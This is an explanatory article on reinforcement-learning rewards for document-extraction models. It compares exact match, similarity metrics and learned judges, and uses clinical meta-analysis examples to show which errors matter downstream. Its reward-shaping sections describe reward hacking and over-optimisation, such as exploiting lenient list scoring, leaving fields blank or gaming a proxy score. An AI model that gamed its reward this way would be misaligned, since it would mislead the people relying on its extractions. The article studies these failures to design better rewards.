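# Replacing rule-based metrics with a learned judge when training extraction models: reward hacking and errors that matter downstream

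## Background on extraction, rewards and learned judges

Information extraction turns a document, such as an invoice, a contract or a clinical trial report, into a fixed set of fields and values. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, 2024) deals with trial reports, whose numbers go into a meta-analysis. Developers can train a language model to do extraction by reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest arrangement, a fixed rule computes the reward by comparing the output with a reference answer. A learned judge, meaning any model that scores outputs, can replace the rule. The trained model may then make fewer of the errors that matter to the people who use the data, or it may only get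 better at producing what the judge scores highly. The reward rises during training in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

### A small extraction task

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business documents, defines extraction as a mapping from a document and a schema to structured data, with evidence for where each value came from. The schema lists the fields and gives each a name, a type and a plain description of what belongs in it. If the document has no answer for a field, the correct output is null, an explicit blank, so inventing a value counts as an error.

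This section uses a small example from the blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026). A military press release reports that Afghan and coalition troops detained three suspected insurgents in Kandahar on 20 February 2011. The schema has four fields, and the reference answer is the date 2011-02-20, the province Kandahar, the event type "detention" and a detained count of 3.

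Suppose an analyst adds up the detained counts from thousands of such releases. An output with 30 in place of 3 makes the total wrong, but one that spells the province "Qandahar" doesn't affect it. The wrong count is a harmful error because it changes the downstream result, and the size of that change is its downstream impact. The odd spelling is a harmless error. Downstream impact depends on the analysis as well as the error. If the analyst were instead counting detention events by province, the misspelt record could be left out of Kandahar's tally, and the wrong number of detainees would have no effect.

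Fields also differ in what counts as a correct value. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, uses the example of a credit agreement. The ID number has to match exactly, the principal amount should allow for rounding, "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower, and the order of the covenants does not matter. The paper also separates omission (leaving out a value that the document contains) from hallucination (supplying one that it does not), because an omission loses true information and a hallucination can send false information into later steps.

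### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the training method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers have since applied to extraction.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, each holding a document and its schema.
2. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.
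3. Score every output.
4. Turn each score into an advantage, which measures how far the output stands above or below its own group.
5. Adjust the policy so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable, then start again.

For an output i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Here is a group of four invented outputs for the press release. The scoring rule is the one in the blog post: the share of fields that match the reference, or zero if the output is not a readable record.

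| Output | Date | Province | Event type | Detained | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2011-02-20 | Kandahar | detention | 3 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| B | 2011-02-20 | Qandahar | detention | 3 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| C | 2011-02-20 | Kandahar | detention | 30 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| D | (a sentence of prose) | – | – | – | 0.00 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 0.625. The squared distances from it average 0.1406, whose square root, 0.375, is the standard deviation. Output A is 0.375 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.375 / 0.375 = 1. Outputs B and C are each 0.125 above it, and D is 0.625 below. (This divides the sum of squares by the group size, the convention that *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on medical images, writes out. Dividing by three instead gives 0.87, 0.29, 0.29 and −1.44, in the same order.)

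B and C get the same advantage, although only C makes the analyst's total wrong. C's advantage is positive because the group contains a worse output. GRPO in this form also gives every token, or word piece, in an output the same advantage, so the "30" in C is reinforced as much as the correct date beside it. The policy can learn which part was wrong only through comparison across many groups.

An output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group. In a group with three perfect outputs, C's advantage drops to −1.73, though its reward is still 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the outputs nearly agree. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's training library warns that this scaling can bias training according to how difficult a question is, and describes a setting to turn it off. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every numerator is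 zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, notes that such groups are common even when the checks are correct. A rule that gives two outputs the same score therefore gives the policy no reason to prefer one of them.

Two mechanisms discourage large changes to the policy in step 5. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

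### Three sources of reward

The loop works the same way whether the score in step 3 comes from a rule, a learned judge or the downstream result.

A rule-based metric is a score that a fixed program computes. Exact match checks whether a value is identical to the reference. F1 suits fields that hold several values, and combines precision, the share of extracted values that are right, with recall, the share of reference values that the model found. If a release names six detainees and the model returns four names, three of them right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.6. *EAGER* (2026) uses an average of F1 scores as one of its rewards for extracting events from text. Similarity metrics are related but less strict, and give partial credit for closeness to the reference, measured by shared words, numeric distance or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent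 meaning). *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) used a reward of this kind to train an extraction model. Both kinds of score are repeatable and take little compute. Developers can also give some fields more weight than others, but they have to know the right weights in advance.

A learned judge can be a reward model, which developers train on labels to give a numerical score. Commonly, a person labels the data by picking the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred output higher. A second language model can do the picking instead. The judge can also be a general language model with a prompt and no special training, often with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. It may grade each output separately or rank the whole group. A judge is attractive for extraction because it might consider the document, the fields and the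 purpose of the data together, and so treat "Qandahar" and "30" differently. Suppose it gave 1 to every output that was good enough for the analyst's total and 0 to the rest. The group above would then score 1, 1, 0, 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training would push the policy away from C, whereas the field-matching rule pushed it towards C.

The downstream result can also serve directly as the reward. Training then uses the extracted data to run the later calculation or answer the later question, and rewards the policy when the result is correct. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) describes this kind of training for small language models that structure long documents before answering questions about them. The reward includes both the correctness of the final answer and a score for the intermediate steps, because the answer alone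 gives too sparse a signal. A correct result can also come from incorrect data. If the model extracts 4 detainees instead of 3 from one release and 2 instead of 3 from another, the total is still correct.

In practice, developers combine rules and learned judges. The blog post describes first using a quick rule to give unreadable outputs a score of zero without running the judge, then scoring the rest with a weighted mix of the two, for instance 30% rule and 70% judge.

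### Proxy rewards and how they fail

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises in place of a better measure, the gold reward. In the running example, the proxy is the share of matching fields, and the gold reward is whether the analyst's total is right. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold reward as something that training never observes. This is usually the case, because developers would train on the gold reward if it were easy to measure. Experiments need a substitute for it, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model because human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed.

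In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that human-trained reward models, AI judges and programmatic checks share a weakness: each reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, and so gives the same score to outputs of different quality. On that view, a learned judge is also a proxy, and it is useful to compare it with a rule by which differences between outputs each one misses.

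A false accept occurs when a judge or rule approves a wrong output, such as output C with its 30 detainees. A false reject occurs when a judge or rule rejects a correct output. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a string comparison rejects "0.5" because the reference has "1/2". The reference itself can also cause a false reject. In the press-release data, 197 of 4,822 records spell a province "paktya" instead of the usual "paktia", so exact matching on those records penalizes a model for using the usual spelling.

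In GRPO, such mistakes directly change the advantages used in training. Suppose the yes-or-no judge should give scores of 1, 1, 0, 0. If it wrongly accepts C, the scores become 1, 1, 1, 0 and C's advantage rises from −1 to +0.58, so the policy learns to repeat the harmful error. If it wrongly rejects B, the scores become 1, 0, 0, 0 and B's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. For example, a reward that checked only whether the province field held a real province would give full marks for "Kandahar" on every document. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, in which a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In its example of a cleaning robot, the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic,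 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy (2 against 1), but lower under the true reward (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth only 2, the two rewards would never disagree in this way. A reward that counts matched fields can fail in the same way, since a correct date and province can outweigh the one number that enters the total.

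Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. For practically any useful reward, some change of policy will raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but the proof doesn't show whether training will find that change.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. For example, the judge's average score might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while fewer of the analyst's totals are correct. Gold reward typically improves first and declines later. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score just as well with the judge on new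 documents, so testing it on them with the same judge would not reveal the problem.

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. For a trained distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

summed over the possible outputs x, and it is zero when the two are identical. Say the starting policy filled the detained count with "3" half the time and "30" half the time, and the trained policy writes "3" in 90% of cases. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A policy that had moved to writing "30" in 90% of cases would also score 0.37, because the measure registers distance and is blind to whether the change was an improvement. Developers use it to limit how hard training pushes on an imperfect reward, either by fixing a maximum, as in the problem that Aouad and colleagues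 study, or by subtracting a multiple of it from what training maximises. Lambert describes a penalty of this kind as standard in most training from human feedback as of 2026, and *DeepSeekMath* set the multiple at 0.04.

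## What an extraction error costs downstream

In the press-release example, an error was harmful if it changed the analyst's total. A general definition has to cover other uses of the data and also give the harm a size. Let x be the true data in a document and x̂ the data that a model extracts from it. D(x) is the decision that somebody would make from the data x, such as recommending a drug, and U(a, x) is the value of decision a when the true data are x. The downstream impact of the extraction is then

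impact = U(D(x), x) − U(D(x̂), x)

which is the value lost by deciding from the extracted data instead of the true data. Both terms value the decision against the true x, because what happens to patients depends on the drug and not on what the model wrote down. An error with zero impact is harmless, and an error with positive impact is costly.

The formula adapts an idea from decision-focused learning, a branch of operations research that trains prediction models on the quality of the decisions they lead to. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider a planner who wants the cheapest decision w but has only a prediction ĉ of the true costs c. They define the loss from the prediction as

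ℓ(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c)

Here w*(ĉ) is the decision with the lowest predicted cost, cᵀw*(ĉ) is the actual cost of that decision, and z*(c) is the lowest cost the planner could have achieved knowing c. In extraction, the extracted values replace the predicted ones.

In their illustration, a driver chooses the cheaper of two routes, using a straight line to predict each route's cost from a single feature. Lines fitted by least squares follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver picks the wrong route over a range of cases. Lines fitted to the decision loss match the data poorly but cross in the right place, so the driver picks the right route for all 20 points. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) describes this as tolerating some error on unimportant parameters to keep the decision near-optimal.

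The loss can also jump, because a tiny change in ĉ may leave the decision unchanged or switch it. This makes the loss hard to train on directly, so Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a smoother upper bound instead. A small extraction error can likewise leave the downstream decision unchanged or switch it.

### One trial and several misreadings

Take a clinical trial with 100 patients in each arm. Under treatment 12 patients have an event, say a stroke, and under control 24 do. The risk ratio (RR) is the event rate under treatment divided by the rate under control, here 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.50. With a and b for the two event counts and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the arms, the usual 95% confidence interval is

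exp( ln RR ± 1.96 · √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂) )

The square root is √(0.0833 − 0.01 + 0.0417 − 0.01) = √0.105 = 0.324, and ln 0.50 is −0.693. The interval on the log scale is therefore −0.693 ± 0.635, or 0.26 to 0.94 as a risk ratio. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the arms, so the result counts as statistically significant.

Suppose a guideline panel recommends the treatment only if the trial shows a significant benefit. If the trial's rates are accurate, recommending the treatment prevents 12 events per 100 patients compared with not recommending it.

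| Extracted data | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Panel's decision | Impact (events per 100 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 24 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.94 | recommend | 0 |
| 13 and 24 | 0.54 | 0.29 to 1.002 | do not recommend | 12 |
| 12 and 25 | 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.90 | recommend | 0 |
| 2 and 24 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.34 | recommend | 0 |
| 24 and 12 (arms swapped) | 2.00 | 1.06 to 3.77 | do not recommend | 12 |
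| Correct counts, wrong publication year | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.94 | recommend | 0 |

Reading 12 as 13 and reading 24 as 25 are both errors of one patient, but the panel loses the whole benefit of the treatment in the first case and nothing in the second. Dropping a digit, so that 12 becomes 2, makes the drug look far better than it is but doesn't change this panel's decision. The same error would badly mislead an economist working out whether the drug is worth its price. Exact match would score each of these errors as one wrong field, the same as a wrong publication year.

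When the decision rule is a significance test, this definition can give an extraction error a negative loss. If the true count were 13 and the model read 12, the panel would recommend a treatment that its rule did not support on the true data, and the formula would count the error as preventing 11 events. Elmachtoub and Grigas's loss is never negative, because their decision from the true costs is the best one by construction. A significance rule isn't best in that sense, because it gives up some probable benefit to avoid acting on chance. Perhaps for this reason, researchers who study extraction errors mostly count changed conclusions in either direction and do not try to value them.

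### Why the document and the extraction are not enough

The entry "12 for the panel" in the table is for an analysis using the risk ratio. If the panel used the risk difference instead, 13 and 24 events would give a difference of −11 percentage points, with a usual 95% interval from −21.7 to −0.3. That interval excludes zero, so the result would still be significant and the same misreading would be harmless.

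The effect of an error also depends on the other fields. If the model reads 12 as 13 and also 24 as 25, the risk ratio is 0.52 with an upper limit of 0.96, so the second error offsets the first and the panel makes the right decision. Adding up a separate penalty for each wrong field would therefore give the wrong total here, however well the penalties were chosen.

How much an extraction error matters also depends on the rest of the evidence. Reviewers often combine trials in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise trials. Suppose they pool the example trial with a second trial of 1,000 patients per arm, which had 120 events under treatment and 200 under control. If they weight each log risk ratio by the inverse of its variance, the pooled risk ratio is 0.59, with an upper limit of 0.72, whether the first trial contributes 12 events or 13. The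 error has little effect because the larger trial has about nine times the weight. Even an error in the publication year can matter if the reviewers include only trials published after a certain date.

An error of one patient changes the risk ratio more when event counts are small. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial with two deaths in the treatment group and one in the control group. Recording the two deaths as one lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1, so the apparent doubling of deaths disappears. In the larger trial above, an error of one patient changed the ratio by about 8%.

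The impact of an error therefore depends on the document, the extraction, data from other documents, and D and U, which belong to whoever uses the data. To tell harmful misreadings from harmless ones, a judge needs a description of the analysis and, for a meta-analysis, the other trials, as well as the trial report and the model's output. If nobody knows the later analysis yet, the judge can at most estimate an average impact over the analyses that are likely to follow. On that average, an error in an event count will usually matter more than one in a publication year, but extracting 12 instead of 13 may matter about as much as extracting 24 instead of 25.

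### Errors in published systematic reviews

The best evidence on real extraction errors comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect all the studies on a question and often pool their results. Other researchers have re-extracted the numbers from the original studies and rerun the analysis. People made these errors, and language models may make a different mix, so the error rates may not apply to them. But a wrong number has the same effect on a pooled estimate whether a person or a model entered it.

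In the largest medical study, Xu and colleagues checked the event counts and group sizes in 201 reviews of the adverse effects of treatments, containing 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trials, against publications, a trial registry and company websites. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the trials. At least one of these trials appeared in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews.

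About half of the errors (49.2%) were plainly wrong numbers. In one, the trial reported 68 patients with heart failure, but the reviewers recorded 482, which was the number who stopped treatment because of side effects. Another 29.9% were ambiguous because the outcome had no clear definition, so nobody could determine the right number. In 12.5%, the trial did not report the outcome and the reviewers assumed that no events had occurred. A null value in the schema is meant to prevent this last kind of error.

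To measure the effect on results, the team corrected the data and repeated the analyses. They excluded meta-analyses without errors, as well as any with an ambiguous error, since there was no correct value to put in. Among the remaining 288, the pooled estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). The direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%), and statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%), almost evenly split between gaining and losing it. Correcting the data in one meta-analysis lowered the odds ratio from 3.82, a significant sign of harm, to 0.93.

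These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained an error. If those with ambiguous errors were affected at the same rate as the rest, extraction errors would have changed the significance of roughly 4% of all 829 meta-analyses. Most errors were harmless by this standard, even though most meta-analyses had one. Results changed by at least 20% in 28.2% of cases with two or more types of error, compared with 10.4% of cases with one type.

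Earlier studies found a similar gap between the number of errors and the number of changed conclusions. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed six of them. In one (Jones and colleagues, 2005), a statistician checked the reviews of a single Cochrane group and found errors in half. All the errors changed the summary results, but according to the study none affected a review's conclusions. In another, Buscemi and colleagues (2006) had the same 30 trials extracted in two ways. Having one person extract and a second check led to significantly more errors than having two people extract independently, but neither method's pooled estimate differed significantly from the reference in any of the six meta-analyses.

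Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) got a less reassuring result for outcomes measured on scales, such as pain scores. They checked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 meta-analyses, and in 63% of the meta-analyses at least one of the two was wrong by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They then replicated ten of the affected meta-analyses in full, and the pooled estimate was off by more than 0.1 standard deviations in seven. According to *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses* (Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues, 2026), one of the meta-analyses was later retracted and two lost statistical significance.

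Swapping the arms changes the result most in the worked example, turning a halved risk into a doubled one. Kitsiou, Paré and Jaana (2013), in *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions*, found a real instance while assessing 24 reviews. Clarke and colleagues (2011) had pooled trials of telemonitoring for heart failure and, for one trial, had swapped the two arms' hospital admissions. Correcting the counts moved the published risk ratio from 0.73 (0.62 to 0.87) to 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93), which was still a significant benefit.

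The correction had a larger effect on I², an estimate of how much of the variation between trials reflects real differences and not chance. It rose from 0 to 46%, presumably because the reversed trial had disagreed with the others and the error made it appear to agree. Somebody who wanted to know whether telemonitoring works on average lost little, while somebody who wanted to know whether it works equally well everywhere got a misleading answer. (I² is itself imprecise with so few trials, as Kitsiou and colleagues point out.)

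### Errors, choices and changed conclusions

Two extractions can differ without either being wrong. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013) compared their own review of hip replacements with two others that covered the same trials. Depending on the outcome and the review, 8% to 17% of the data points differed because of errors and 8% to 42% because the reviewers had made different but defensible choices, such as whether to count a planned operation.

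One error swapped two group sizes, 91 and 89, which barely changed the event rates. Most pooled results were also similar across reviews. But for repeat operations after 13 years, one review's data gave a risk ratio of 0.33 (0.17 to 0.64) and another's gave 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01), so only the first was statistically significant. Both errors and choices contributed to that difference.

*Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, 2009) reports the closest thing to an experiment on how differences in extraction affect meta-analyses. Five experienced methodologists and five PhD students each extracted data from the same 45 trials, for ten meta-analyses, without seeing the published results. Pairs of extractors agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations on 53% of trials but only 31% of pooled results. Of the 100 pooled results,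 14 led to a different conclusion from the published review. Of those 14, seven lost significance, three gained it, and four significantly favoured the opposite arm.

All four reversals came from one meta-analysis with only two trials, so the disagreements had little chance to average out. Most disagreements were over which group, time point or scale to use, or whether to include a trial. Misreading and typing errors affected only four trials. One trial did not report the standard deviations needed for the calculation. The five students left it out, while the five methodologists each filled in different values. A reference answer for that field would record one methodologist's judgment, and a reward based on it would penalise the other four.

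Other replications mix extraction errors with errors in finding and selecting studies, which makes extraction errors look more harmful than they are. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ford and colleagues (2010) of 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Significance changed in four of them, by far the worst result in this literature. But the reviews had also missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35, in addition to making 80 extraction errors.

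Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten meta-analyses, at first without seeing the published results. Eight differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its interval, and one changed significance. The change in significance was the replicators' own mistake, because nobody had told them about an exclusion. After they resolved such problems, five still differed by more than 10%, but none changed its conclusion. With only ten meta-analyses, the true rate of changed conclusions could be as high as 28%.

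The calculations done after extraction seem to add little error. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, reran 111 meta-analyses from the data already extracted. Their results were within 10% of the originals for 104 of them, and they found no changes to the conclusions.

The pattern also holds outside medicine. *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* (Maassen, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) could not reproduce 224 of 500 results that 33 meta-analyses had taken from individual studies, mostly because the meta-analyses did not explain how they had selected or computed them. The overall discrepancies were small and affected 13 of the 33 meta-analyses. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues, 2025) re-extracted 5,703 results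 from 246 studies. Using the new data and adding results that the originals had missed changed the interpretation of 5 of 41 meta-analyses. The team had checked only about a fifth of the underlying studies. When they restricted the analysis to those, the interpretation of 3 of 15 meta-analyses changed.

Pollo and colleagues also object to counting every change of significance as a changed conclusion. In one meta-analysis the lower limit moved from −0.01 to just above zero while the estimate stayed at about 0.2, and they argue that this should count as a successful replication. The objection applies to the worked example as well, because an upper limit of 1.002 is hardly different evidence from 0.94. Reading 12 as 13 does as much harm as the table shows only if the panel follows the threshold strictly, and it would affect a panel that weighed the whole interval much less. Pollo and colleagues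 worry more about results entered with the wrong sign. They found many of these, and such errors can do more damage than imprecise results when the effect is large.

Because errors rarely changed conclusions, Mathes and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save effort by double-checking the main outcomes and giving less attention to details such as patient characteristics. This would weight fields by their likely downstream impact, so an error in an event count would weigh more than one in the publication year. But writing 12 for 13 and writing 24 for 25 would get the same weight, because both are errors in an event count.

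## Rewarding extraction with rules and similarity metrics

Weighting fields by their likely impact is one way to make a rule-based reward reflect how much harm errors do. How well this works depends on how the rule scores each field and what else the total reward includes.

### Checking the form of the output

Many rewards begin with a validity gate, which gives unreadable outputs zero. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), a system for parsing documents, gives zero to any output that is cut short or is not valid JSON, a text format for structured data. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a model for reading Thai documents, uses a milder penalty that takes 0.1 off a multiplier for each type of structural fault, down to a minimum of 0.6. An answer with a content score of 0.9 and two types of fault therefore earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

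Models learn the required format faster than the correct content. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports that during GRPO training, outputs met the structural rules first and their content improved later. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured output from images, reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of outputs that fitted the schema but improved field accuracy only slightly. The reward may therefore rise mainly because more outputs can be parsed.

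### Exact match and F1

The simplest content score is the share of matching fields, as in the press-release example. But if a correct blank counts as a full match, a model can earn a lot of reward by leaving every field empty. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) scores 19 fields per invoice and gives up to 1 for a value, 0 for missing a value that is there, and only 0.3 for a correct blank. On an invoice with ten empty fields, a blank output would then earn 3/19, or 0.16, instead of 10/19, or 0.53.

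The lower credit for correct blanks protects against omissions but also encourages hallucinations. Suppose a model assigns probability p to the document containing a value, and would read it correctly if so. Filling in the field scores p on average, and leaving it blank scores 0.3 × (1 − p). Unless the rule also penalises invented values, filling in the field scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.23. With full credit for correct blanks, p would have to be above 0.5.

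F1 extends exact matching to lists and nested records. For charts, *Typhoon OCR 2* treats each path through the record, together with its value, as one item and computes F1 over the items.

### Partial credit in Extract-0

Exact match gives no credit to a correct description in different words. Godoy designed the reward for Extract-0, an extraction model with 7 billion parameters, to avoid this. The reward is the average of the field scores, or zero if the output is not valid JSON or lacks a required field. With p as the extracted value and g as the reference, each type of field has its own score s:

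- Numbers lose credit in proportion to their relative error: s = max(0, 1 − |p − g| / |g|).
- Dates lose half their credit for every year of error: s = 0.5^(d/365), where d is the gap in days.
- True-or-false fields need an exact match.
- For other text, the score is the cosine of the angle between u and v, the embeddings of p and g: s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For lists, an algorithm pairs extracted items with reference items so that the total similarity is as high as possible, using only pairs whose similarity is above 0.35. The score is then

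s = 2 · Σ sᵢⱼ / (|P| + |G|)

where the sum runs over the pairs, and |P| and |G| are the lengths of the extracted and reference lists. If the reference names two regulators and the model returns three, two of which match at 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 2 × 1.7 / 5 = 0.68. When every match is perfect, the formula gives the ordinary F1.

The threshold of 0.35 removes chance resemblances, but it is low enough that guessing can raise the reward. When a reference item is unmatched, adding a guess with similarity s to it raises the list's score if s is more than half the current score. So if a list scores below 0.7, any guess that passes the threshold earns extra reward, even if it is only loosely related to the missing item. Godoy does not report models padding their lists this way.

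Embeddings also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that the models generally struggled to capture numerical details. The paper gives 2% versus 20% growth as an example of a difference that matters. Extract-0's separate rule for numbers helps only if the value is stored as a number. In the three training examples that Godoy prints, all the reference values are lists of text, and two of the schemas ask for an equation exactly as it appears in the document. A wrong exponent in one of those equations would probably reduce the reward very little.

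In another example from Godoy, "John Smith" scores almost as well as "John P. Smith", though the initial could matter legally. He suggests weighting errors by their downstream impact, or training a language model on a large set of human-annotated extractions and using it as the reward.

### The trial errors under these scores

Suppose the schema in the earlier clinical trial example has ten fields, including the two event counts and the publication year, and the model gets one field wrong.

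| Error | Impact (events per 100 patients) | Reward, exact match | Field score, relative difference | Reward, relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 read as 13 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| 24 read as 25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Year 2019 read as 2009 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 12 read as 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.917 |

Relative difference puts the first three errors in a sensible order, but only because an error of one is a larger share of 12 than of 24. Reading 12 as 11 would also score 0.92, even though it wouldn't change the panel's decision. The order also depends on how the schema labels the fields. If it declared the publication year as a date, an error of ten years would score about 0.001 and become the worst in the table.

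The gaps between the first three rewards are tiny, but GRPO divides by the spread within the group and can make them large. In a group with one perfect output and the first three errors, reading 12 as 13 gets an advantage of −1.52, so training discourages that error. If the output that reads 12 as 2 replaces the perfect one, the advantage of reading 12 as 13 rises to +0.46, and the new output gets −1.73. Training then reinforces the error that changes the panel's decision and discourages one that doesn't.

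Field weights fix part of this. The weighted reward is

R = Σ w_f · s_f / Σ w_f

where w_f is the weight of field f. Give each event count a weight of 5 and the other eight fields a weight of 1. With exact matching, a wrong year now scores 17/18, or 0.94, and a wrong event count scores 13/18, or 0.72. The policy has a much stronger reason to get the counts right, which is what most analysts would want.

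Reading 12 as 13 and reading 24 as 25 both score 0.72. Weighting the treatment count more heavily than the control count would give these errors different scores, but reading 12 as 13 would still score the same as reading 12 as 11, an error of the same size in the same field. A field's weight applies equally to all such errors, but how much an error matters depends on the value, the direction of the error and the other fields.

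In practice, developers may choose weights for other reasons. *LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to extract entities and the relations between them from scientific papers, with a weight of 1 on entity F1, 2 on relation F1 and 0.5 on format. These weights differ only by type of task, so a wrong relation is penalized the same whether or not anyone's conclusion depends on it.

### What Extract-0's benchmark score measures

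On 1,000 test tasks, Extract-0 scored 0.573, compared with 0.464 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.457 for GPT-4.1. The score is the training reward, averaged over tasks that Godoy held out from training. The test tasks came from the same pool of synthetic examples as the training tasks, and because many of these examples recombine fields from the same documents, the model may have trained on some of the test documents. Extract-0 had therefore been trained to increase this reward and to match the wording and level of detail of this pool's reference answers, while the OpenAI models had not. The comparison shows that a model trained on this reward scores higher on held-out tasks of the same kind. Finding out whether Extract-0 makes fewer errors that matter downstream than GPT-4.1 does would require a different measure.

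Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the validity gate. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the reference answers, the average reward was 0.507 and 79.9% of outputs were valid JSON. After reinforcement learning the figures were 0.573 and 89.0%. Since invalid outputs score zero, dividing the reward by the share of valid outputs gives the average for the valid ones, which rose only from about 0.635 to 0.644. Better validity alone would account for more than four-fifths of the improvement. (The newly valid outputs might come from harder documents, in which case this calculation hides some progress on content.)

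### Fuzzy F1 as a stand-in for a judge

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES*, train with a rule-based reward and test with a learned judge. Their models write scripts that extract facts from groups of similar web pages, each fact being a triple of subject, relation and value. The reward is a fuzzy F1, which pairs extracted triples with reference triples and gives partial credit for matching characters. In testing, Llama-3.3-70B marks each pair as right or wrong, and the judged F1 counts only the right ones. Using the fuzzy score in training avoids calling a language model to judge every output.

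Character matching can score an answer with a wrong number higher than a correct answer that is worded differently. One such metric divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of both strings. With "treatment, strokes, 12" as the reference, it gives 0.95 to "treatment, strokes, 13" but 0.88 to "treatment, stroke events, 12".

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.957 between the fuzzy and judged scores across ten baseline systems, which is strong evidence that the fuzzy score separates good systems from bad ones. However, GRPO involves ranking several outputs from the same model, and the baselines had not trained on the fuzzy score, so they had not learned to exploit it. The two scores also rank some of the ten systems differently. GPT-4o writing scripts had a fuzzy F1 of 44.5 and a judged F1 of 24.4, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reading the pages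 directly had a slightly lower fuzzy F1 of 43.5 but a higher judged F1 of 29.9.

Training on the fuzzy score raised the judged score. On websites outside the training data, judged F1 rose from 8.0 to 19.9 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.4 to 28.1 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The lower figures are for the same models without this training, given two examples and up to three attempts. This is good evidence that training on an imperfect rule can improve extraction when a model's initial performance is low.

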